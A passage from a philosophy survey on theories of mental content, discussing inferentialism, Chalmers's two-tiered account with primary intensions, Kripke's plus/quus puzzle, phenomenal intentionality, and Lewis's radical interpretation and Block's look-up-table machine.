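The condition works well for logical symbols but would exclude many useful concepts. Brandom (2007) says in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* that anyone who applies the concept TEMPERATURE commits herself to inferences from the circumstances in which it applies to the consequences of applying it. A cook who acquires the concept may then be able to infer from the height of a column of mercury that the milk will soon boil. This new inference makes the concept more useful, but it also means the concept isn't conservative.

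Inferentialists who want to explain truth-conditions can appeal instead to Peacocke's proposal that a concept's content must make its basic inferences preserve truth. TONK's two rules can't both preserve truth, because if P is true and Q is false, the introduction rule requires P TONK Q to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false. Some versions of the proposal require only that the inferences preserve truth as far as possible. Under these versions, P TONK Q could mean "P and Q", "P or Q", just "P" or just "Q". Each reading makes one rule fail to preserve truth, and only when P is true and Q is false, so these versions give no reason to prefer one reading over the others.

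Chalmers claims that nobody can have a concept with TONK's role. He argues that the inferences that constitute a concept must be a priori, and that an inference from an arbitrary P to an arbitrary Q can't be. This is convincing if "a priori" means that the thinker is entitled to make the inference. But a sufficiently confused person could be disposed to follow both of TONK's rules. Anyone who holds a theory based on dispositions therefore has to say that the confused person's symbol lacks a determinate content, which seems right anyway.

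### Competent speakers who break the rules

Timothy Williamson argues that no particular inference is necessary for having a concept. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he imagines a man called Peter who rejects "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks the sentence is true only if there are vixens, because he takes "every" to imply existence. He also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes don't exist. His views are silly, but he speaks ordinary English and other people can argue with him about foxes.

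Williamson also discusses a real expert, the logician Vann McGee, who published a counterexample to *modus ponens* in 1985. *Modus ponens* is the inference from "If P then Q" and P to Q, and is the obvious candidate for an inference that gives IF its content. McGee's example was the 1980 American election, in which the Republican Ronald Reagan led the Democrat Jimmy Carter in the polls, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind. People who had seen the polls had reason to believe both that a Republican would win and that, if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson, because Carter would then be the more likely winner. Whether or not McGee was right, nobody would say that he didn't understand "if".

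Chalmers answers that a logician who has mastered a concept will still be disposed to make the standard inferences in thought, even if his theory rejects them. This is plausible for simple cases. If McGee believes that the match is off if it rains, and sees rain, he presumably concludes like everyone else that the match is off. It is less plausible for the election example, which is effective only to the extent that people are not inclined to draw the conclusion. The inferentialist could say that only the simpler instances of *modus ponens* give IF its content.

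Chalmers also answers that his account gives only a sufficient condition for mastering a concept. A counterexample would therefore be someone who makes the right inferences but still lacks the concept. Williamson's characters don't qualify, because they have the concept without making the inferences. The answer works, but Chalmers then has no explanation of what the characters' concepts mean if they really do lack the dispositions to make those inferences.

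### Arthritis

Burge's patient, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, fails in a different way. He knows that he has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years, and that it is painful, but he isn't disposed to infer from "This is arthritis" that the trouble is in a joint. When his doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in joints, he gives up his belief and asks what is wrong with his thigh. We would naturally say that he had a false belief about arthritis, and so had the concept all along.

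Chalmers distinguishes possessing a concept from mastering it. The patient possesses the concept because he relies on a community that uses it. Chalmers restricts his theory to people who have mastered their concepts, which is a large restriction, since most people rely on experts for much of what they say about diseases, trees and metals.

He therefore suggests that reliance on others may itself involve inferences. The patient may be disposed to infer from "I have arthritis" that he has the disease called "arthritis" in his community, which would make his concept pick out the disease doctors call by that name. *Brandom's Burdens* objects in passing that a pattern of deference isn't an inferential role, but a readiness to make this inference surely is one. A more serious worry is that the patient's concept now differs from that of the doctor, who doesn't defer to anyone. Chalmers accepts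 such differences. He thinks users of a name like "London" often associate different primary intensions with it, and that they can communicate as long as these aren't too different and pick out the same thing.

### Do thoughts have their roles because of their contents?

Ann thinks that Tom is a bachelor and infers that he is unmarried. A natural explanation is that she does so because of what the first thought means. But if thoughts have their inferential roles because of their contents, those roles can't also be what gives them their contents.

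This objection is hardest to answer if the role consists of the inferences that Ann *ought* to make. Whether she ought to infer UNMARRIED seems to depend on what she is thinking, since the inference would be bad if BACHELOR meant "baker". Brandom observes that even philosophers who explain content in terms of reference agree that a sentence with different correct inferences would mean something else. They think that reference fixes the content, which then determines which inferences are correct. So the close connection between content and correct inference is no evidence that the inferences fix the content.

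A normative inferentialist could hold that the norms don't depend on anything else, but then she hasn't explained content in natural terms. If she says that the norms depend on Ann's dispositions, her theory begins to resemble the dispositional one. Norms also don't help to select the privileged inferences. If Ann thinks it permissible to infer UNTIDY from BACHELOR and Ben doesn't, they disagree about norms, and the inferentialist still has to say whether this difference affects the concept.

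Chalmers thinks that dispositions avoid the circularity more easily than norms do. Ann's disposition to move from BACHELOR to UNMARRIED presumably has a cause in her brain that can be described without saying what either symbol means. For the inferences that fix content, Chalmers is willing to give up the common-sense view of mental causation, on which content explains such dispositions. The idea that what a person ought to infer depends on what she thinks is much harder to give up, because it seems to be part of what a norm of inference is.

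The theory must still explain what makes the transition an inference and not just one event causing another. If an inference is a transition between judgements, and judgements have contents, the theory has assumed content after all. Chalmers hopes to identify inferences by structural features that don't depend on any specific content. He concedes that his account still presupposes intentionality in general, and so isn't a complete naturalistic theory.

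Fodor finds another possible circle in Peacocke's account of AND. Peacocke requires a thinker to find the basic inferences compelling "because they are of these forms". If the form of an inference is her *reason* for accepting it, she apparently has to recognize it as an inference with "and", which takes the concept that Peacocke is trying to explain. Fodor similarly argues that nobody could acquire AND by learning that "P and Q" is true if and only if P is true and Q is true, because she would need AND to understand the rule. If the form only *causes* her to accept the inference, she needn't have any thoughts about the form. Fodor doubts that either reading is adequate, but the causal one avoids this circle, since a system can follow rules for "and" without first understanding a statement of them, as computers do.

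### Three proposed marks

A dispositional inferentialist thus needs a mark that picks out the inference to UNMARRIED without mentioning its meaning or its justification. Chalmers considers three.

Peacocke proposes that the privileged inferences are *primitively compelling*, meaning that the thinker doesn't accept them on the basis of anything else. Ann probably infers that Tom is untidy because she believes that most bachelors are, so this inference doesn't qualify. For Chalmers's purposes, "compelling" has to describe how she actually thinks, not how she should. But then a deep enough prejudice would also qualify. If Ann grew up hearing jokes about untidy bachelors, she may pass from BACHELOR to UNTIDY without relying on any other belief, just as she passes to UNMARRIED.

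The second mark comes from Quine's discussion of revisability, on which the privileged inferences are those that a thinker would never give up. This lets in too much, since most people hold some ordinary beliefs about the world just as firmly, such as the belief that there have been dogs. It also leaves out provisional inferences. People usually infer that someone knows a thing if she believes it truly and with good reason, but they withdraw the conclusion on learning that she was right only by luck. Chalmers thinks that even such provisional inferences may help to fix the content of KNOWLEDGE.

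Finally, a priori inferences may have a distinctive feel. Inferring UNMARRIED from BACHELOR does seem different from inferring UNTIDY, at least to someone who reflects on it. But familiarity might produce the same feeling, and Chalmers allows that some empirical inferences may have it too.

He thinks all three are imperfect and that the search for better ones is an open research programme. He says the most serious objection to dispositional inferentialism is the difficulty of finding a mark that doesn't presuppose content. The mark has to exclude inferences like the one to UNTIDY but include enough others that people who have mastered a concept actually make some of them.

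Chalmers suggests that an imperfect mark might still yield contents close to the usual ones and useful for many purposes. How close would depend on the thinker. If Ann's prejudice passed the test, her concept BACHELOR wouldn't apply to a tidy unmarried man. She would be right to say that no bachelor is tidy, and Ben, who knows several tidy ones, would only be using the word differently.

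## Perceptual content first, inferential role second

Even if someone found a perfect mark and could list exactly the inferences that give Ann's concepts their content, the list would connect her thoughts only with one another. Chalmers therefore proposes a two-tiered theory, in which a small set of basic concepts gets its content in some other way, largely through perception, and the remaining concepts get theirs from inferences that connect them with the basic ones. A toy example shows why inference can't fix the content of every concept.

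### Three people and two predicates

Imagine a thinker whose language of thought has three names, ROSA, SAM and TINA, and two predicates, TALL and SINGS. Rosa and Sam are tall but Tina isn't, and only Sam sings. On the usual interpretation, each name refers to the person who bears it, TALL applies to tall people and SINGS to people who sing.

We can now rotate the referents, so that ROSA refers to Sam, SAM refers to Tina and TINA refers to Rosa. The predicates change to match, so TALL applies to Sam if Rosa is tall, to Tina if Sam is tall, and to Rosa if Tina is tall. SINGS changes in the same way. Given the facts, TALL now applies to Sam and Tina, and SINGS applies only to Tina.

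| Thought | Usual interpretation | Rotated interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ROSA IS TALL | True (Rosa is tall) | True (TALL applies to Sam) |
| SAM IS TALL | True (Sam is tall) | True (TALL applies to Tina) |
| TINA IS TALL | False (Tina isn't tall) | False (TALL doesn't apply to Rosa) |
| ROSA SINGS | False (Rosa doesn't sing) | False (SINGS doesn't apply to Sam) |
| SAM SINGS | True (Sam sings) | True (SINGS applies to Tina) |
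| TINA SINGS | False (Tina doesn't sing) | False (SINGS doesn't apply to Rosa) |

Every simple thought keeps its truth value, so every compound formed with AND, OR or NOT does too. General thoughts also keep theirs. EVERYONE WHO SINGS IS TALL is true on the usual interpretation because Sam is the only singer and he is tall. It is true on the rotated interpretation because SINGS applies only to Tina, and TALL applies to her as well.

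On the rotated interpretation, ROSA IS TALL is true when TALL applies to Sam, and TALL applies to Sam exactly when Rosa is tall. So in every possible situation, the two interpretations agree about which sentences are true. A valid inference is one that can't lead from truth to falsehood, so they also agree about which inferences are valid. Nothing in the thinker's reasoning therefore determines whether ROSA refers to Rosa or to Sam.

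The rotation preserves the truth-conditions of whole thoughts, so one might consider it harmless. A simpler change, however, alters truth-conditions too. If ROSA and SAM exchange referents and the predicates stay as they were, every logically valid inference remains valid, but ROSA SINGS changes from false to true. A theorist could exclude this exchange by requiring that most of the thinker's beliefs be true. That requirement would not exclude the rotation, which leaves all her true beliefs true.

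The rotated meaning of TALL is peculiar. Some philosophers, following David Lewis, hold that certain properties are objectively more *natural* than others and so are better candidates for what people think about. This added constraint may well exclude the rotated meaning, but it doesn't come from inference.

### Plus and quus

Numbers raise a similar problem. Kripke's doubt about what someone means by "+" if she says that 57 + 65 = 5 applies equally to a thinker who never gives an odd answer. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, considers a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the thinker to compute with. Let N be such a number, and define "quus", Kripke's name for a deviant partner of "plus", as follows:

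- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than N;
- x quus y = 5 otherwise.

Both functions give the same answer to every sum she has done or could do. Her dispositions cover only finitely many sums, while addition covers infinitely many, so her answers can't determine which function she means by "+".

### Carnap's horse

Chalmers's solution comes from a debate about definitions. Bertrand Russell held that people compose all their concepts from a few simple ones, and that each simple concept rests on acquaintance, a direct awareness of the thing it stands for. If this were right, a theory of content would only have to explain the simple concepts and how they combine. But proposed definitions nearly always fail. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described justified true beliefs that weren't knowledge, and philosophers found counterexamples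 to later definitions too.

Chalmers draws a more hopeful lesson from this history, that people can usually say whether a concept applies to a case if they have a full enough description of the case. Gettier's readers had no correct definition of knowledge, yet they could tell that his cases weren't knowledge.

In 1955 Carnap had proposed to find out what "horse" means for a speaker in much this way. An investigator gives her descriptions or pictures of possible cases and asks of each whether it is a horse. Her dispositions to answer fix the range of cases to which her word applies. The method can't work for all words at once, because she has to understand the descriptions. Chalmers accepts this limitation and builds his theory around it:

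1. Basic concepts, such as concepts of colour and distance, have contents that don't depend on inferences from other concepts.
2. Descriptions composed of basic concepts specify *scenarios*, which are complete ways the world might turn out to be.
3. From each description, the thinker can infer whether a given thought is true in that scenario.
4. The thought's primary intension is the function from scenarios to truth values that makes all these inferences preserve truth.

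The thinker can infer that WATER IS H₂O is false from a description that puts XYZ in the rivers and lakes, as on Twin Earth, so the thought's primary intension has the value "false" at that scenario. The descriptions specify possible worlds, and not merely further states of her mind, because the basic concepts already refer to things in the world. The thought's actual truth value is the value of its primary intension at the scenario that corresponds to the actual world.

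Single concepts have primary intensions too. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for Venus as it appears in the evening and in the morning, respectively. Chalmers says in his lecture slides *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism* that their primary intensions pick out the evening star and the morning star. In some scenarios these are different bodies, which explains how a rational person could doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

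On the slides, only the inferences that lead to a thought determine its content. The inferences that lead away from it follow automatically, since if a description rules out a thought, the thought also rules out that description. Chalmers applies this to "boche", an insulting word for Germans. Its users infer "boche" from "German" and "cruel" from "boche". The first inference gives the word its content, so it applies to Germans, and the second is a bad inference. In his later lecture, inferences in both directions count, but only if they are a priori, which also excludes the inference to "cruel".

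Nobody can take in a complete description of a world, so Chalmers orders concepts with the basic ones at the bottom and allows each concept's content to depend on inferences from any concepts below it. A thinker can then classify a case from a short description in familiar terms.

### A stopped clock

The concept of knowledge shows how such inferences could fix a content without adding up to a definition. Chalmers suggests a ranked list of rules, which in plain words are roughly these:

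1. If it isn't true that p, the person doesn't know that p. (Conclusive)
2. If she doesn't believe that p, she doesn't know it. (Conclusive)
3. If it is true that p, and she believes it with justification, she knows it. (Provisional)
4. If her belief is grounded in a falsehood, she doesn't know it. (Conclusive)
5. If she is right by luck, she doesn't know it. (Provisional)

One goes down the list until a conclusive rule applies. If none does, the last provisional verdict stands, and if there is no provisional verdict either, the case is indeterminate. (The archived text of the lecture has a stray negation in the third rule, so that justified true belief would count against knowledge and no rule could ever yield the verdict that someone knows. The slides have the rule right.)

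Suppose a traveller looks at a station clock that shows three o'clock. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, so under the third rule she provisionally counts as knowing the time. But she is relying on the false assumption that the clock is working, so the fourth rule overrides the third, and she doesn't know the time. This is a Gettier case, and most people agree with the verdict.

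| Case | Rules that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She misreads a working clock and gets the time wrong | 1 | She doesn't know |
| She reads a working clock correctly | 3 | She knows |
| She reads the clock that stopped twelve hours ago | 3, then 4 | She doesn't know |
| She happens to read the only working clock in a shop full of stopped ones | 3, then 5 | She doesn't know, unless a further rule applies |

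The primary intension of KNOWLEDGE must respect these verdicts by making the conclusive rules preserve truth in every scenario and the provisional rules preserve truth in as many scenarios as possible. A rule that overrides another takes priority. Applying "as many as possible" requires a way to measure sets of scenarios, and Chalmers leaves the details for later work.

Chalmers's list of rules ends with "and so on", and it certainly needs more rules. Someone who happens to look up just as she passes a working clock is lucky, but she still learns the time. Another rule would have to distinguish her luck from that of the customer in the clock shop, and it couldn't describe the customer's luck as the kind that prevents knowledge, because that would use the concept the rule was meant to explain. Chalmers expects any short list to go wrong in some hard cases, and so to determine only an approximate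 primary intension. He compares the analysis of concepts to biology, whose principles have exceptions, rather than to physics, with its strict laws.

### Blocking the rotation

Suppose the thinker who knows Rosa, Sam and Tina has basic concepts of height and is disposed to infer THAT PERSON IS TALL from THAT PERSON IS OVER 1.8 METRES HIGH. She is looking at Rosa, who is 1.9 metres high. Since the contents of her basic concepts are fixed, her premise is true. On the rotated interpretation, TALL doesn't apply to Rosa, so her conclusion is false. The rotated interpretation is wrong because it makes a content-fixing inference lead from truth to falsehood.

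The names need similar treatment. If she recognizes Rosa by sight, she infers THAT IS ROSA from a thought about how the person in front of her looks. That conclusion would be false if ROSA referred to Sam. Both cases depend on her ability to pick out the person she is looking at, which is why Chalmers also treats THIS and I as basic.

Williams doubts that fixing perceptual contents is enough to fix the contents of other thoughts. Perception and action concern only what is nearby, so a theorist could keep their contents fixed while permuting which distant objects a person's thoughts are about. Chalmers replies in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that concepts of distance apply beyond the range of perception. Suppose a person can see for 100 metres and has a basic concept of being one metre apart. By chaining 200 of these distances, she can think that there is something 200 metres away.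 The content of her thought follows from its logical structure and the content of ONE METRE APART, so no permutation of distant objects can change it.

Chalmers's reply to Williams works only if the basic concept stands for the same relation everywhere. A critic could suggest that ONE METRE APART means one metre apart within 100 metres of the thinker and two metres apart beyond that. This "bent" relation agrees with the ordinary one wherever she can look, just as quus agrees with plus wherever she can calculate. The reply therefore assumes that the first tier already distinguishes straight relations from bent ones.

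### The next number

His solution for "plus" makes the same assumption openly. Write S(y) for the successor of y, meaning the next whole number after it. Two rules define addition:

- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

By these rules, 3 + 2 = S(3 + 1) = S(S(3 + 0)) = S(S(3)) = 5. If someone accepts the rules and SUCCESSOR means successor, she can't mean quus by "+". The second rule requires 1 + N to be the successor of 1 + (N − 1), so 1 + N must be N + 1, whereas 1 quus N is 5. This holds even if she has never thought about N, because the rule covers all numbers.

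But the argument fails if the content of SUCCESSOR is not already fixed. The trick with the three people works for numbers too. If N and N + 1 swap places, SUCCESSOR leads from N − 1 to N + 1, then to N, and then to N + 2. If we reinterpret "+" and the number symbols to match, both rules still hold. On this interpretation, adding 1 and N − 1 gives N + 1 instead of N, and the thinker would never notice the difference.

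Chalmers avoids this by placing SUCCESSOR in the first tier. He expects the first tier to supply relations with "rails to infinity", which settle every case in advance, and inference to then construct more complicated relations from them. The problem then arises for only a few arithmetical concepts instead of all of them. Kripke's challenge to those few is as strong as before, because people have found the successors of only finitely many numbers.

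Pautz starts in almost the same place. He suggests that people without language could think about small numbers and about "the next number", and that number words extended this ability. When people introduced "+", the most natural rule for it was the one for addition, not quus. So Pautz uses both Lewis's idea of naturalness and a basic arithmetical concept. Perhaps he needs both, because something must also explain why "next" doesn't switch to a different rule at N.

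### Information, function or acquaintance

Chalmers's construction doesn't depend on any particular account of the first tier. An informational theorist could say that a basic concept of red gets its content by correlating with red things. A teleosemanticist could appeal to Neander's theory of perception. In either case, thought would inherit contents from perceptual states, as when someone sees a red square and accepts what she sees.

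These theories explain colours and edges fairly well, but it is less clear that they can distinguish straight relations from bent ones. No human ancestor ever responded to the bent part of a bent relation, so a history of responses fits both relations equally well. A teleosemanticist may say that the straight relation better explains why the responses were useful. That answer would be plausible for distance, but much less so for SUCCESSOR, since numbers don't cause anything.

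Chalmers prefers a theory based on consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes a family of such theories, which explain what mental states are about at least partly by what it is like to have them. Chalmers thinks that someone who experiences red may be acquainted with redness, in roughly Russell's sense, and that this acquaintance gives her concept RED its content. This redness is a simple quality that surfaces appear to have. He calls such qualities "Edenic", and they may differ from any property physicists find in surfaces.

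Mendelovici also begins with immediate contents, which depend on what experience is like. As Chalmers describes her theory, these are often quite thin, and a person's other thoughts have further contents because the person can "cash them out" in immediate ones. Since cashing out a thought is a kind of inference, Chalmers counts this as another two-tiered theory.

Pautz gives the most detailed argument against basing the first tier on information or function. He imagines a planet where every object is black or white on the outside and contains a smaller object that nobody can reach. The inner object is red if the outside is black, and green if the outside is white, because a very fast chemical process links the two colours. Karl, who evolved there, looks at a black object. His brain state has a history of responding to black surfaces, and through them to red interiors. Does he experience black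 or red?

Pautz thinks that a theory based on such responses faces a dilemma. Either it implies that there is no fact about which colour someone is experiencing, which he finds incoherent, or it identifies consciousness of a colour with one of two nearly identical causal relations rather than the other, which seems arbitrary.

Neander's theory might avoid this indeterminacy, because it makes content depend on which response was selected for the sake of the other. If the inner colour was a sign of ripeness, say, and the outer colour was useful only as a clue to the inner one, Karl's state would represent red. But nothing in the story requires either colour to have been more important. Pautz's argument also assumes that the character of an experience consists in what it represents. Papineau rejects this assumption, so he can accept that Karl's state has indeterminate content while Karl's experience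 has a definite character.

In a second argument, Pautz imagines a brain that forms by chance in empty space and goes through the same states as Karl's. Pautz cites research suggesting that experience depends on processing inside the brain, and concludes that this brain would have the same experience of a round tomato as Karl. Its experience would represent something round, even though the brain has no evolutionary history and has never encountered anything round. A teleosemanticist who already accepts the usual verdict on Swampman will probably deny this conclusion.

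Mendelovici uses a related case, a brain in a vat connected to a computer. If the brain's thoughts are about states of the computer, its thought that it isn't in a vat may be true. She insists that the brain is still mistaken about something, and says that phenomenal intentionality explains what it is mistaken about. Papineau, in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, shares the intuition but doubts that phenomenal intentionality is the right kind of explanation. The case therefore gives some reason to accept a notion of content that doesn't depend on surroundings, but it doesn't show that such content has to come from consciousness.

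Galen Strawson thinks that an experience of understanding makes thoughts about numbers determinate. If so, consciousness would settle whether someone means plus or quus, and the second tier might seem unnecessary. Pautz argues against extending the role of consciousness in this way, because it would require a huge number of unexplained laws, each linking a certain brain state to a thought about plus and not quus. He also asks readers to consider arithmetical sentences of increasing length. A person may understand them all, in the sense that she can explain them if asked, but at some point her momentary experience is surely too coarse to contain their exact meanings, and there is no obvious point in the series where this begins. This seems right, and it is a good reason to use consciousness for colours and shapes and some other resource for arithmetic.

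The choice of a first tier also affects Chalmers's claim that primary intensions are narrow. If basic contents depend only on experience, and experience only on the brain, then any exact duplicate of a thinker shares all her primary intensions. If they depend on evolutionary history, Swampman has no basic contents and therefore no primary intensions. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, suggests that perceptual states may have both kinds of content. When a rock flies at someone's head, her state has the function of responding to approaching objects, but it also appears to her that something is coming towards her. A duplicate without her evolutionary history would share that appearance.

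Chalmers doubts that anyone can explain acquaintance in physical terms, for much the same reasons that he doubts this about consciousness, so his theory leaves the foundation of all content unexplained. He says that a partial naturalization that takes acquaintance for granted is "naturalization enough" for him. His 2025 paper on AI systems doesn't mention these doubts. There he summarizes his view as giving the central role in perception to "something like information" and the central role in cognition to inferential role. The difference between information and acquaintance is important because an investigator can measure what a state correlates with, but has no comparable test for whether a system is acquainted with anything.

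### Scrutability, basic concepts and ordinary thinkers

The third step of the construction, from descriptions to verdicts, relies on a controversial thesis. A sentence S is *a priori scrutable* from a description D if someone reasoning ideally could know that if D then S, without any further evidence. In his book *Constructing the World* (2012), Chalmers argues that all truths are scrutable from a fairly small class of truths. His main candidate, which he calls PQTI, combines

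- all microphysical truths (P);
- all truths about conscious experience (Q, from "qualia");
- a statement that this is all there is (T);
- truths such as who "I" am and when "now" is (I).

The lecture assumes scrutability without defending it. If the thesis is false, even an ideal reasoner given a complete description sometimes can't tell whether a concept applies, and the concept's primary intension is undefined in those cases. Anyone who agrees with Quine about the a priori will also reject the terms Chalmers uses to state the thesis.

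A further difficulty, even if the thesis is true, is that 7 + 5 = 12 has the same primary intension as Pythagoras's theorem, because all mathematical theorems are true in every scenario. Chalmers can distinguish the two thoughts by the primary intensions of the concepts in them. He also suggests counting only inferences that are valid by meaning alone. But mathematical and moral truths may not follow from other truths in this way. If they don't, the basic descriptions must include some of them.

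Pautz tries to do without scrutability. On his account, a community begins with words for things its members can already think about, and then adds new words in layers. Each layer comes with rules for accepting sentences that contain the new words when people accept certain sentences in the old ones. The old words don't have to settle every truth. Since people's dispositions are finite and include mistakes, Pautz relies on naturalness to select the right rule. He also gives spoken language a much larger role than Chalmers does. He argues that a person without language could believe that three shells are in front of her, but not that 167 are, because nothing in her experience would favour 167 over 168. His theory is less uniform as a result, since he needs one account of beliefs that depend on language and another of those that don't. He also admits he has no general account of what it is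 to accept a sentence.

Chalmers's list of basic concepts is longer than the phrase "perceptual content first" suggests. He gives the following as leading candidates:

| Kind of concept | Examples | Possible source of content |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and other sensory qualities | colour | Acquaintance |
| Phenomenal | conscious | Acquaintance |
| Indexical | I, now, this | Acquaintance |
| Spatiotemporal | space, time | Perhaps acquaintance |
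| Logical | not, there exists | Acquaintance or inferential role |
| Mathematical | set, number, successor | Acquaintance or inferential role |
| Concerning laws | law | Acquaintance or inferential role |
| Concerning what depends on what | in virtue of | Acquaintance or inferential role |
| Evaluative | ought, good | Acquaintance or inferential role |

Perception could plausibly supply most or all of the contents in the top four rows. The rest include several concepts that informational semantics and teleosemantics couldn't explain. Chalmers calls them structural and considers two explanations of their content. One is that people have a kind of intellectual acquaintance with negation, laws and value, an idea he takes seriously but doesn't explain. The other is that each structural concept has a distinctive inferential role that doesn't depend on any particular other concepts.

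The second explanation is attractive for NOT but risky for SUCCESSOR, because inferential role alone couldn't exclude the interpretation on which N and N + 1 change places. That was why SUCCESSOR was put in the first tier. Some philosophers of mathematics would say the exchange makes no difference, because numbers are only positions in a pattern and the pattern remains the same. If they are right, inferential role may be enough for arithmetic. But a thinker's finite dispositions would still have to determine the whole infinite pattern, and Kripke argued that they can't.

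Finally, ordinary people may not be disposed to make enough of the right inferences. Chalmers considers asking what they would conclude if they could take in a complete description of a world, but notes Kripke's doubt that this question has a definite answer. He therefore relies on simpler inferences, like those about knowledge. Few of these are conclusive, because almost any inference simple enough for an ordinary thinker has exceptions. Provisional inferences are probably much more common. For example, a person who has never thought about stopped clocks may still be disposed to withdraw her claim that a traveller knew the time once she hears that the clock he read had stopped.

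A child who says she knows where the biscuits are may have no such disposition. Chalmers can say that, like Burge's patient, she has a concept she hasn't mastered, so his theory doesn't cover her. But he concedes that if actual thinkers almost never have the required dispositions, the account will need much more work before it applies to them.

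## Teleosemantics for perception, interpretation for belief

A child who says she knows where the biscuits are may lack the dispositions that would give her concept of knowledge its content, but others can easily tell what she thinks about the biscuits. She pushes a chair against the cupboard and climbs up, which makes sense if she wants a biscuit and believes that the tin is on the top shelf. Interpretivism turns this everyday way of understanding people into a theory of content, on which a person has the beliefs and desires that the best rationalizing interpretation assigns to her.

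Williams combines interpretivism about belief and desire with teleosemantics about perception. In Imperfect Cognitions' *The nature of representation interview* (2015), he says interpretivism attracted him because it would cover all content if it worked. He thought the alternatives handled special cases, such as medium-sized objects and their visible properties, but doubted that they could explain the word "of" or highly theoretical beliefs.

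### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an investigator who wants to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. She starts with all the facts about Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what his particles are doing, his history, and what would have caused what. From these she has to work out

- Karl's beliefs and desires, as we would express them;
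- the same beliefs and desires, as Karl would express them;
- what the sentences of Karl's language mean.

Lewis uses the investigator only to dramatize the problem, since nobody could know that many physical facts about anyone. He is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how people find out about minds. He assumes that two people who were physically alike in every respect, including their histories, couldn't have different beliefs.

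His answer relies on the common-sense theory of persons that everyone tacitly uses. He extracts six principles from it, two of which largely determine what beliefs and desires to attribute to Karl. Under the principle of charity, Karl believes and desires what he ought to by our standards, with allowances for his evidence and training. He may have had misleading evidence, or never have learned to like raw eel. Under the rationalization principle, his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have the highest expected utility, or close to it, given those beliefs and desires.

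The other four principles concern language. Karl speaks pig Latin. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he should want to say it only when one is, and he should expect the same of others. His language should have finitely many rules. His speech should normally reveal his beliefs, and those beliefs should be the same whether he or the investigator puts them into words.

Some critics object that people are far too irrational for this theory, but Elliott (2023) replies in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis required only near-enough rationality, with plenty of room for error. Elliott also explains that Lewis treats contents like the numbers people use for temperatures. Just as those numbers help people keep track of which things are hotter than others, contents help them keep track of what a person's states cause and what causes those states. The theory therefore doesn't need inner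 sentences, or even a separate inner state for each belief.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine's indeterminacy implies that no account of someone's meanings and beliefs is ever uniquely correct. Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. Different meanings for Karl's words may yield the same truth-conditions for his sentences, and a compulsive thief's desires may be too confused for any interpretation to fit well. But if someone proved that two interpretations that gave Karl different beliefs both satisfied every principle perfectly, Lewis would conclude that the list of principles was incomplete, a view he offers as a credo rather than an argument.

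### Ramsey, Davidson and Dennett

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the first theory of this kind in the 1920s. As Chalmers describes it, Ramsey took certain preferences for granted and used them to define how strongly a person believes and desires things. Suppose a farmer's preferences show that he values a good harvest at 10, a bad one at 0, and selling his field now at 7. He is indifferent between selling the field and keeping it, which will bring a good harvest if it rains and a bad one if it doesn't. If p is his degree of belief that it will rain, then 10p + 0(1 − p) = 7, so p is 0.7. But a preference for a good harvest already has content, and Lewis wants to explain where such content comes from.

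Davidson begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that an interpreter can't know a speaker's beliefs in detail before understanding his words, and so must work out beliefs and meanings together. Suppose Karl holds "Ionlay!" true whenever a lion approaches. The sentence might mean that a lion is near, or it might mean that a zebra is near, in which case Karl keeps making mistakes. The principle of charity favours the first reading because it makes Karl right. Since Davidson's method starts from sentences, it can't be used on a creature that has no language. Lewis thinks that the method puts too much weight on speech, which he treats as one kind of behaviour among others.

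To take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something is to predict its behaviour by assuming it is rational and working out what it ought to believe and want. He holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in detail this way is a believer. Lewis instead treats a system of beliefs and desires as an inner state that causes behaviour.

### The giant look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that two systems could be disposed to behave in exactly the same ways even though only one is intelligent. His best-known example is a machine that converses by teletype for up to an hour. Only finitely many such conversations are possible, because nobody can type infinitely fast. The programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything a judge might type at each stage of each conversation. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints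 the stored reply.

Nobody could build this machine. If a judge had just 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of ten turns, the table would need to cover 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, conversations. But the machine seems possible in principle, and it would answer any question as sensibly as a person would, without thinking about it. Block concludes only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligence. He doesn't conclude that intelligent creatures must work as humans do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology was different.

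Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence. This is hard to accept, since the machine would say whatever a sensible person might say. If we describe its behaviour as repeating its programmers' words, we are already describing how it produces its answers.

The example is a problem for the simplest form of interpretivism, which assigns beliefs and desires to a whole person on the basis of evidence and behaviour. A robot that works by a look-up table could behave exactly as Karl does. Every interpretation that makes sense of Karl's behaviour makes equally good sense of the robot's, so on this view the robot would share his beliefs and desires. Williams concludes that an interpretation must assign contents to the inner states that come between perception and action. In his book he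 usually takes these to be sentences in a language of thought.

### Sally and the tomato

Williams's theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains perceptions and intentions, which get their contents from functions. Following Neander, he holds that a perceptual state represents what it has the function of being produced by. An intention represents the movement it has the function of producing. He calls these contents *source intentionality*, because interpretation takes them as given.

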